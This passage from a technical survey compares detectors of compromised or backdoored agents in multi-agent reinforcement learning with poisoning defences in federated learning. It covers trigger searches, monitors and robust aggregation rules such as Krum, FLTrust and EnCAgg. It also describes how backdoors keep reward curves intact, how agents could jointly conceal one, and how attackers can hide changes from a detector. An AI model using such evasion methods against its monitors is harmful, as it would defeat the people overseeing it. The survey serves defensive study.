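*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a central monitor with access to all observations and actions. The monitor combines two LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network. The first learns from examples labelled normal or attacked. Whatever it classifies as normal goes to the second, which predicts the agents' actions and raises an alarm if an agent takes an action with a low predicted probability. The cut-off was 10% in environments with five actions and 5% in StarCraft, which had nine.

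The table gives results for one agent targeted by an attacker with full knowledge of the policies. Recall is the true positive rate per step, and precision is the share of flagged steps that were attacked.

| | Recall, quarter of episode attacked | Precision, quarter of episode attacked | Recall, whole episode attacked | Precision, whole episode attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | 83% | 37% | 96% | 91% |
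| Deception game, 2 agents | 85% | 28% | 92% | 84% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 91% | 39% | 98.5% | 90% |

When the attack covered only a quarter of the episode, more than 60% of the flagged steps were normal. Lischke and colleagues argue that missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, but in their design a human reviews what the first network flags, so false alarms create extra work for the reviewer.

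Precision rises with the share of attacked steps even if the detector's error rates stay the same, so the higher precision in longer attacks doesn't show that the detector works better on them. The first network also needs labelled examples of attacks, and it may do worse on attacks or faults unlike those examples.

Detecting hostile behaviour from several steps together can be much more accurate than judging each step alone. In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2024) tried to recognise such behaviour from the observations of the agent under attack. Standard classifiers such as random forests reached about 71% accuracy on single steps. With time series as input, accuracy rose to about 98%, both for whole episodes and for live classification at each step. Reacting to these detections raised the win rate against hostile opponents by about 17%.

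A rough calculation makes this jump plausible. If classifications of single steps were independent and each was right 71% of the time, a majority vote over 21 steps would be right 98% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, so a vote would need more of them to reach that accuracy, but a classifier can also learn patterns that span several steps. The opponent in this experiment was playing against the agent, so it's unclear how far the result applies to a team where the attacker pretends to cooperate.

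### What use during training would require

These detectors mostly apply to agents that someone compromises after training. Both detectors by Kazari and colleagues learn what is normal from finished policies, but policies keep changing during training. Suppose a predictor has learned that a teammate takes action A 90% of the time and B otherwise, which gives the teammate an average score of −0.22. If the teammate improves and starts choosing B half the time, its score falls to −1.10, and the detector may flag it even though it has only learned. A faulty agent that has stopped learning would still score −0.22 and go undetected.

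Retraining the predictors regularly would keep them up to date, but they could then learn a bad agent's behaviour as normal, especially if it changes gradually. Exploration also makes detection harder, because agents in training try actions partly at random, which spreads the predicted probabilities more evenly and brings the scores of unusual actions closer to zero. The first moves in Tag caused this problem even after training had finished.

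In a simulator, the engineer can read every agent's current policy, so the monitor can calculate the action probabilities exactly instead of predicting them. Comparing these probabilities with the actions that reach the environment would expose robot 3 almost immediately, since its policy selects the lift action but its arm doesn't move. It would also expose an attacker that overwrites actions. It would miss an agent that has learned a harmful policy, because that agent's actions would match its policy.

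To catch a harmful policy, the monitor would need an independent baseline for how a healthy agent learns. Clean training runs with different random seeds could provide one by showing how much healthy agents' behaviour varies at each stage. The engineer could then inject faults into new runs and count how often the monitor flags the right agent, a healthy one or no agent. None of the action-based studies here included this experiment.

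### Backdoors that leave the curve intact

A backdoor leaves the reward curve unchanged if its trigger never appears in training, but an attacker can also include the trigger without lowering the recorded reward. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. In one task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. When the trigger is present, the altered reward function rewards the agent for entering the lava instead. The agent can then earn a good reward with or without the trigger, and a curve of the altered reward rises much as it would in clean training. A curve of the original reward would reveal the failures, but the monitor would have to compute that reward separately.

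Triggers can look natural. In one version of the task, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which can occur by chance. In another environment, nearby objects triggered the harmful behaviour by moving into particular positions around the agent. A malicious teammate might be able to trigger it in the same way.

The programme tried only briefly to plant backdoors in multi-agent systems. It succeeded in a pursuit task by fine-tuning a trained agent with an altered reward. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could be much harder to find if several agents shared the harmful behaviour between them or helped conceal it.

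One way to find a backdoor in a finished policy is to search for its trigger. *PolicyCleanse*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, does this for simulated ants and humanoids that compete in pairs, for example by racing to a goal or wrestling. In the backdoors they studied, the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, after which the agent fails.

1. The inspector freezes the policy under test.
2. A new opponent trains against it and earns more when the tested agent earns less. It acts for 40 steps against an ant, or 10 against a humanoid.
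3. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps. If the tested agent's reward falls abnormally during this time (or, in the humanoid games, if the agent falls over), the opponent has probably found a trigger.
4. The inspector repeats the search from different random starting conditions.

The waiting period helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary defeat, because a triggered agent keeps failing even when its opponent does nothing, and a healthy agent shouldn't.

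For each type of agent and game, Guo and colleagues tested 50 policies with backdoors and 50 without. With 500 random seeds, the method classified every policy correctly. A single search was much less reliable, finding a trigger within 2,000 training iterations in at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids. The lower rates came from backdoors that made the agent act randomly or stand still, which cause it to fail less often. In another test, three seeds were enough to find every backdoor, but at a success rate of 11.6%, an inspector would need 38 seeds for a 99% chance of finding one.

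The method only finds backdoors that reduce the tested agent's reward. It would miss one that makes an agent leak information or favour an attacker without lowering its own reward. In a cooperative team, the inspector also can't tell from a fall in the shared reward whose backdoor the opponent triggered. The inspector could test one agent at a time among teammates known to be healthy, if such teammates exist.

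Reese and colleagues say that searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. They also warn that methods often fail when moved from one kind of AI to another, and that clean models can have natural weaknesses that behave much like planted backdoors. Inspecting a clean policy could therefore raise a false alarm.

An inspector with access to a policy's parameters could also compute its Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how much each action's score changes when each input changes slightly. Unusual sensitivity to an irrelevant input, such as the colour of a wall, would be suspicious. But derivatives describe only small changes around the inputs tested. If part of the network becomes active only when an input exceeds 5, and all the test inputs are below 3, that part contributes nothing to the Jacobian, so the inspector would still need inputs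 close to the trigger.

### When the actions are hidden

The action detectors all need someone who can observe what each agent does. Sun and Wang drop this requirement in their August 2026 paper. In their model, a central learner plans an action for every agent. A fixed but unknown group of compromised agents knows the plan and can replace its own planned actions with others. The learner observes the reward and the next state, but not the actions the agents actually took.

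The learner aims to find a policy that does well even against the worst replacements. Sun and Wang prove that it can't always tell from its observations whether it has found one. Two cases illustrate why. In both, agent 1 is honest, agent 2 is compromised, and each can play 0 or 1. The team always earns 1 when agent 2 plays 0. When agent 2 plays 1, the team earns 1 only if agent 1 has chosen the safe action, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

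If agent 2 always plays 0, the team's reward curve stays at its maximum throughout and the two cases produce identical data, so the learner cannot discover which action is safe. Whatever it does, in at least one of the cases it will choose the unsafe action in at least half of the episodes on average, and agent 2 could exploit this at any time.

This holds even if the learner knows that agent 2 is compromised, so identifying the culprit isn't enough to protect the team. The team can solve the problem by removing or replacing agent 2, but if it has to keep working with agent 2, it needs to know what agent 2 could do, which past behaviour may not reveal.

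The outlook is better when the compromised agents always do their worst, because the data then show the learner what it has to defend against. Sun and Wang's method guarantees that the total shortfall from the best secure policy over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as $K$ grows. If the attackers hold back, the bound has an extra term for the difference between the harm they do and the harm they could do.

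The method relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm, and its guarantee is far from practical for deep reinforcement learning. For example, five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions. With 100 states and 25 steps per episode, it takes about 20 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms, before the bound improves on the trivial one, which assumes the team loses everything in every episode.

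## How detection compares with anomaly detection in federated learning

Most gradient-based detectors for reinforcement learning adapt ideas from federated supervised learning, in which participants called clients jointly train a model, such as an image classifier, each on its own fixed set of labelled examples. Researchers have tested defences against many more attacks there than in reinforcement learning. Their results are a useful guide, but some differences between the two settings affect the detectors' basic assumptions.

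### Four families of detector

Krum judges updates by their distance from each other. The server assumes that at most $f$ of $n$ clients are bad and gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. It then uses the single update with the lowest score. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest clients' work. Practitioners often prefer it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum.

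*FLAME* (2021) describes a defence against backdoors that compares the directions of updates:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two updates, which ignores their lengths, and groups updates that point in similar directions.
2. It keeps the main group and discards the rest.
3. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median.
4. It averages the updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that got through.

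In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of its own and computes an update $g_0$ from it. A client's trust score is the cosine between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$S_i=\max\{0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\},\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

The second formula rescales every update to the length of the server's update, then takes their weighted average. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server's own data provide the reference.

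FLDetector compares each client with its own past. If the joint parameters move from $w^{t-1}$ to $w^t$, an honest client's gradient should change by a predictable amount. The server therefore predicts

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+H^t\,(w^t-w^{t-1}),$$

where $H^t$ is an estimate, based on recent rounds, of how the gradient changes with the parameters. The suspicion score is the average prediction error over the last $T$ rounds:

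$$s_i^t=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\big\lVert \hat g_i^{\,t-r}-g_i^{\,t-r}\big\rVert .$$

*FedSECA* (2024) sets $T$ to 10 and describes the final step, in which a statistical test estimates how many clusters the scores form. If there is more than one, the server splits the clients into two groups and keeps the group with the lower scores.

A detector that learns from history can learn to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal, a problem that also affects predictors of teammates' actions. To prevent this, the server in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) replaces any flagged client model before the forecasting model trains on the latest round. The replacement is either an earlier model from the same client or the joint model.

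### How well they work in supervised learning

The broadest comparison is FLPoison, a 2025 benchmark by Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues. Their paper, *SoK*, has the same short title as the cybersecurity review mentioned earlier. They tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They also varied how evenly they split the data among clients and how many training steps each client took before reporting. The table gives averages in per cent. Model poisoning here means corrupting the updates, and targeted attacks aim to make the model give particular wrong answers.

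| | Plain average | Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | 62.4 | 58.4 | 76.6 | 92.0 |
| Accuracy under model poisoning, photographs | 57.2 | 60.2 | 67.4 | 72.0 |
| Success rate of targeted attacks, digits | 76.7 | 29.1 | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Success rate of targeted attacks, photographs | 57.9 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 46.3 |

No rule is best in every setting. FLTrust kept accuracy highest, but targeted attacks on photographs still succeeded almost half the time. Krum stopped most of those attacks but did worse than plain averaging when attackers corrupted the updates in the tests on digits. In its original tests, FLAME reduced the success rate of one well-known backdoor attack to 0% on every dataset. The benchmark's average of about 20% covers seven attacks, so it doesn't contradict that result. But the difference suggests that a defence's own paper can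 be a poor guide to its general performance.

Raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on digit data lowered accuracy by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with FLTrust. Using a trusted reference therefore seems to help more than improving how clients are compared with each other, at least when the reference data closely match the clients' data, as they did here.

FLPoison measures accuracy and attack success, so it doesn't show how often each rule excluded the right clients. It also leaves out FLDetector. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector and found that it often could not accurately identify malicious clients during training. The paper attributes this to honest clients' data differing too much.

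The same paper proposes FLForensics, a method that looks for malicious clients after an attack, starting from an input that the model got wrong. It identified them with an accuracy of 1 or nearly 1 in every experiment. In reinforcement learning, the search could start from a failed episode, but nobody would know in advance whether the episode failed because of an attack or by chance.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes existing detectors for misclassifying many honest clients. Its alternative, SafeFL, creates artificial data from the sequence of joint models and measures each client's loss on it. SafeFL is meant to reduce false alarms, but one version treats a client as honest only if its loss is below the median, so it flags at least half of the clients even when all are honest.

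Some newer methods also exclude clients even when there is no attack. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) describes a server that groups clients into two clusters and drops the cluster whose models are farther from the previous joint model. If all clients are honest, the server will still drop those that learned most in that round.

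Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such forced exclusions in *EnCAgg*. Their server has a few clients that are known with certainty to be honest.

1. The server compresses all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most.
2. It chooses a radius from the distances between the known honest updates.
3. It groups updates that lie within this radius of each other, and uses the known clients to find the honest group.
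4. A small neural network generates artificial updates around the edge of that group, so that honest updates slightly outside can join it when the server repeats the grouping.
5. The server averages the real updates in the group and discards the rest.

The table gives accuracy on photographs under an attack that shifts updates slightly away from the honest average.

| | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
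|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

These numbers are impressive, but Krum and the plain average didn't use known honest clients. At 60%, 12 of the 20 clients were malicious, and up to four of the eight honest ones could be known to the server. The server could have averaged only those four clients' updates, and no attack by the others could have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well that would work, so it's unclear how much the clustering adds. The comparison also omits FLAME and FLDetector.

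EnCAgg compresses client updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, so an informed attacker can hide its changes in the dimensions that are removed. In a test of this attack with 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a plain average. The attack was fairly weak, since even the plain average kept 95.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients. A stronger attack may be hard to hide, because a large change would make its own dimension one of the two that EnCAgg keeps.

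### An honest agent that finds a better strategy

An unusual update in supervised learning usually reflects unusual data, but in reinforcement learning it can also come from an agent that has discovered something useful. Suppose ten agents share a policy in identical mazes with two doors. The policy takes the familiar door 99% of the time, but the other door gives a return 100 higher. Each agent plays 20 episodes per round and uses the familiar door's return as its baseline.

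The update has two parts. The first adjusts walking speed, and the agents send values from 0.6 to 1.4. The second adjusts the preference for the new door. An agent that never tries the new door sends 0 for this part, while an agent that tries it once sends

$$\frac{0.99\times100}{20}=4.95 .$$

An agent has an 18% chance of trying the new door at least once in a round. Suppose exactly one of the ten agents does so, and it sends 1 for the speed part. The true gradient for the second part is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99. The outlier is therefore too high, but the nine normal-looking updates are too low because they contain no information about the better door.

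| Rule | How it judges the discoverer | Second part of the joint update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Same weight as everyone else | 0.50 |
| Krum ($f=3$) | Score of 123, against 0.2 for the best agents | 0 |
| FLAME | 79 degrees away from the others, so excluded | 0, apart from added noise |
| FLTrust, server hasn't tried the new door | Trust score of 0.2, against 1 for the others | 0.02 |
| FLTrust, server has tried it once | Trust score of 1, against 0.2 for the others | 1.8 |
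| FLDetector | Prediction error of 5, against about 0.3 | 0 if it excludes the agent |

The weight FLTrust gives an agent depends on what the server happens to try. If the server also plays 20 episodes, there is an 82% chance that it never tries the new door, and FLTrust then gives little weight to the agent that did.

FLDetector counts the discovery twice. The agent probably won't try the new door again in the next round, but the server now predicts another large update, so the error is again about 5. Over a ten-round window, this raises the agent's score to about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others. If the policy keeps using the new door this rarely, 87% of agents will find it at least once within ten rounds. Most honest agents will then have high scores, and an attacker could hide among them.

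EnCAgg would also discard this update, because it lies far outside the group. It could do so even if the agent were known to be honest, since clients known to be honest help to locate the group but aren't automatically included in it. Taking the median has a similar problem, although it doesn't flag any agent. The median's second part stays at zero unless at least five of the ten agents try the new door in the same round, which happens about once in 45 rounds.

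A malicious agent trying to steer everyone to a harmful door could send exactly the same vector as the discoverer, so analyzing that vector alone cannot distinguish them, but testing the resulting policy could. With a step size of 0.5, the discoverer's update raises the use of the new door from 1% to about 11% and the average return by about 10. A server would usually detect this after 100 test episodes of each policy.

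### Point by point

Few experiments compare the two settings directly, so most of the verdicts below rest on arguments or on evidence from one setting.

| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning | Detection in reinforcement learning is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed datasets | Data change with the policy | Harder | Argued |
| Clients have different labels | Agents have different environments and explore differently | Harder | Measured for labels, mostly argued for agents |
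| Often moderate gradient noise | Often very high gradient noise | Harder | Calculated for simple cases |
| Server may have clean data | Server may have a copy of the environment | Easier if the copy is accurate | Tested separately in each setting |
| Accuracy as a health check | Return as a health check | Harder for small changes, easier for recognising a better strategy | Argued |

FLDetector's prediction formula remains valid in principle when an agent's data change, as long as the environment stays the same, because the true gradient is still a fixed function of the parameters. Sampling noise is a bigger problem. A client that uses its whole dataset sends the same gradient whenever it receives the same parameters, but an agent plays new episodes every time, so its gradient varies. In the earlier one-step task without a baseline, with 64 episodes per round, the difference between two honest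 updates has a standard deviation of 0.93 even if the policy hasn't changed, while the true gradient is only 0.25. The server also has to estimate $H^t$ from such noisy differences. In a cooperative team, the formula fails even without noise, because teammates' learning changes each agent's gradient.

Predictions could still be useful when agents report at different times, for example because their episodes differ in length. In *SecureAFL* (2026), a supervised method, the server estimates the updates of clients that haven't reported and combines them with each new update it receives. If the new update looks malicious, the server uses only the estimates. But estimates based on a malicious client's past updates can also be harmful, so rejecting one update doesn't remove all of the attackers' influence.

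FLPoison provides the clearest measurements of heterogeneity. It compares even data with uneven data, where clients have different mixtures of labels. The MinMax attack sends the most harmful update it can find that is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The more honest updates differ, the more room the attacker has. On digits, with one local training step per round, average accuracy across defences under this attack fell from 87.2% with even data to 27.6% with uneven data. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. Under the same attack, the drop was much smaller on photographs when clients took several local steps (73.9% to 71.7%).

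In reinforcement learning, honest agents send different updates for two reasons. Exploration makes updates differ even between agents in identical environments, but these differences average out over many rounds. Differences caused by different environments persist, and a longer history makes them look more suspicious.

*Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa, 2023) proposes a detector that runs on the server. The server measures how far each client's parameter changes lie from the median of the other clients' changes and averages this distance over an interval of several rounds. If the average exceeds a threshold, the server marks the client as suspicious for that interval. It ignores a client that it has marked in more than half of all intervals, but keeps checking and can readmit it. Shalom and colleagues prove that the server eventually ignores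 all attackers and no honest clients, provided that it marks each attacker more than half the time and each honest client less than half the time.

The same mechanism can permanently exclude an unusual honest agent. If the intervals are independent, an ordinary honest agent that the server marks in 40% of them has about a 2% chance of exclusion after 100 intervals. The chance rises to 97% for an honest agent that the server marks in 60% of intervals because its environment is unusual. Shalom and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that all clients' data have the same distribution. Their simulations had one attacker among 5, 10 or 20 clients and measured classification error rather than how often the detector was right. The closest test of heterogeneity in reinforcement learning is by Fang and colleagues, who added noise to rewards, but this noise doesn't create lasting differences between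 agents.

For gradient noise, Krum's original guarantee gives a concrete comparison. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states its condition as

$$2\left(h+f\cdot\frac{h-2+f(h-1)}{h-f-2}\right)\operatorname{Var}(g)<\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 ,$$

writing $h=n-f$ for the number of honest agents, $\nabla J$ for the true gradient and $\operatorname{Var}(g)$ for the variance of an honest update. With three bad agents out of ten, the factor in front of the variance is 83, so the noise must have a standard deviation below 11% of the true gradient. In the one-step task without a baseline, each agent would need more than 36,600 episodes per round to satisfy this. Even with one bad agent out of ten, it would need more than 10,100. With the ideal baseline, the condition holds after a single episode. This is another reason to improve the learning algorithm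 before the detector.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work well with fewer episodes. The condition also fails late in supervised training, when the true gradient approaches zero. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) reports a related problem in supervised learning, where a scoring method gave more weight to an attacker that reversed its gradient once updates had become tiny, because the attacker's model was almost identical to the previous joint model.

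Local training steps complicate the comparison with federated learning. In the FLPoison benchmark, most defences resisted corrupted updates better when clients took several steps before reporting. Maity and Mitra avoid such steps in reinforcement learning because honest agents' copies of the model drift apart. Both could be right, since several steps may cancel out small random differences but give persistent ones time to grow. Repeating the FLPoison comparison with agents in identical environments and then in different ones would help to settle this.

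A server with its own copy of the environment has an advantage over FLTrust's server, which depends on a fixed clean dataset that may not represent the clients' data. The server with the environment can generate new experience for every version of the policy and measure the return directly. But FLTrust's formula may work badly if the server plays too few episodes. In the one-step task without a baseline, a server that plays 64 episodes gets the wrong sign for its own update in about 35% of rounds, and in those rounds it gives zero weight to every agent whose update has the right sign. With one parameter, rescaling also makes every accepted update equal to the server's own, so the agents contribute nothing to the result.

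Return is usually a noisier health check than accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, or 0.5% of its score. If a policy's return averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, the server needs 10,000 episodes for the same relative precision. Detecting a collapse takes far fewer episodes. But return measures what the agents are trying to improve, so a better strategy raises it even if the update looked suspicious.

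### Secure aggregation hides the culprit

All four families need information about individual updates. Secure aggregation hides that information from the server to protect the participants' data. In a common design, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds the number to its message, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose three agents want to send 0.8, 1.0 and −12. Agents 1 and 2 share the number 5, agents 1 and 3 share 3, and agents 2 and 3 share 7.

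| | Real update | Added or subtracted | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | +5 +3 | 8.8 |
| Agent 2 | 1.0 | −5 +7 | 3.0 |
| Agent 3 | −12 | −3 −7 | −22 |
| Sum | −10.2 | 0 | −10.2 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. Real protocols choose them so that a single message reveals nothing about the agent's update. But the server couldn't attribute a fall in the joint policy's return to agent 3. It also couldn't compute a median or a trimmed mean, so it would have to use a plain sum, which a single Byzantine agent can control.

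Some detection rules could still work when individual updates are hidden. Krum needs only the distances between updates, so a protocol could support a similar rule by revealing those distances and the sum of the accepted updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) combines secure aggregation with protection against Byzantine participants. The distances do leak some information, since they show which participants have similar data. FLDetector would be harder to support because it compares each update with a prediction from that participant's past updates, which would also be hidden.

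The system could also reveal sums for small groups and change the groups every round. Suppose 30 agents form six groups of five, and one persistently bad agent always makes its group's sum look abnormal. The first round leaves four honest suspects. Each has a 4 in 29 chance of being grouped with the bad agent again, so on average 0.55 honest suspects remain after the second round and 0.08 after the third. With noisy policy gradients, the bad agent's group won't always have an abnormal sum, so the search would take longer. The agents would also lose some privacy, because a sum over five agents hides less than a sum over 30.

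### What deployed systems can add

*SoK* reports that federated learning is already used for word and emoji prediction on Google's keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit ratings for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank. These are prediction tasks. *SoK* also notes that Shejwalkar and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of attacks on production federated learning considered only small numbers of malicious clients. *SoK*'s own benchmark uses only simulated attacks, with up to 48% malicious clients, and EnCAgg's experiments go up to 80%.

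Reliable attribution depends heavily on the realistic share of compromised clients. If ten of 10,000 phones are compromised, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 109 phones, about 100 of them wrongly. If the server limits every update to the same length, the ten compromised phones can supply only about 0.1% of the total. Limiting each client's influence may then be more useful than trying to identify attackers.

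In a small group, even one bad agent is a large share. If ten hospitals train a treatment policy together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the group. The high shares of bad agents in reinforcement learning experiments are therefore not necessarily unrealistic, although three bad agents out of ten would still require several separate failures or some coordination. A low share of compromised phones would be weak evidence of a low share among hospitals or robots.

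Of the reinforcement learning systems discussed so far, the training run in *INTELLECT-2* is the closest to open deployment, because anyone could connect a computer. Contributors sent generated text instead of gradients, so the run provides no evidence about gradient detectors. The number of removed workers would also be an unreliable estimate of the number of attackers, because the checks can reject output from faulty or outdated machines.
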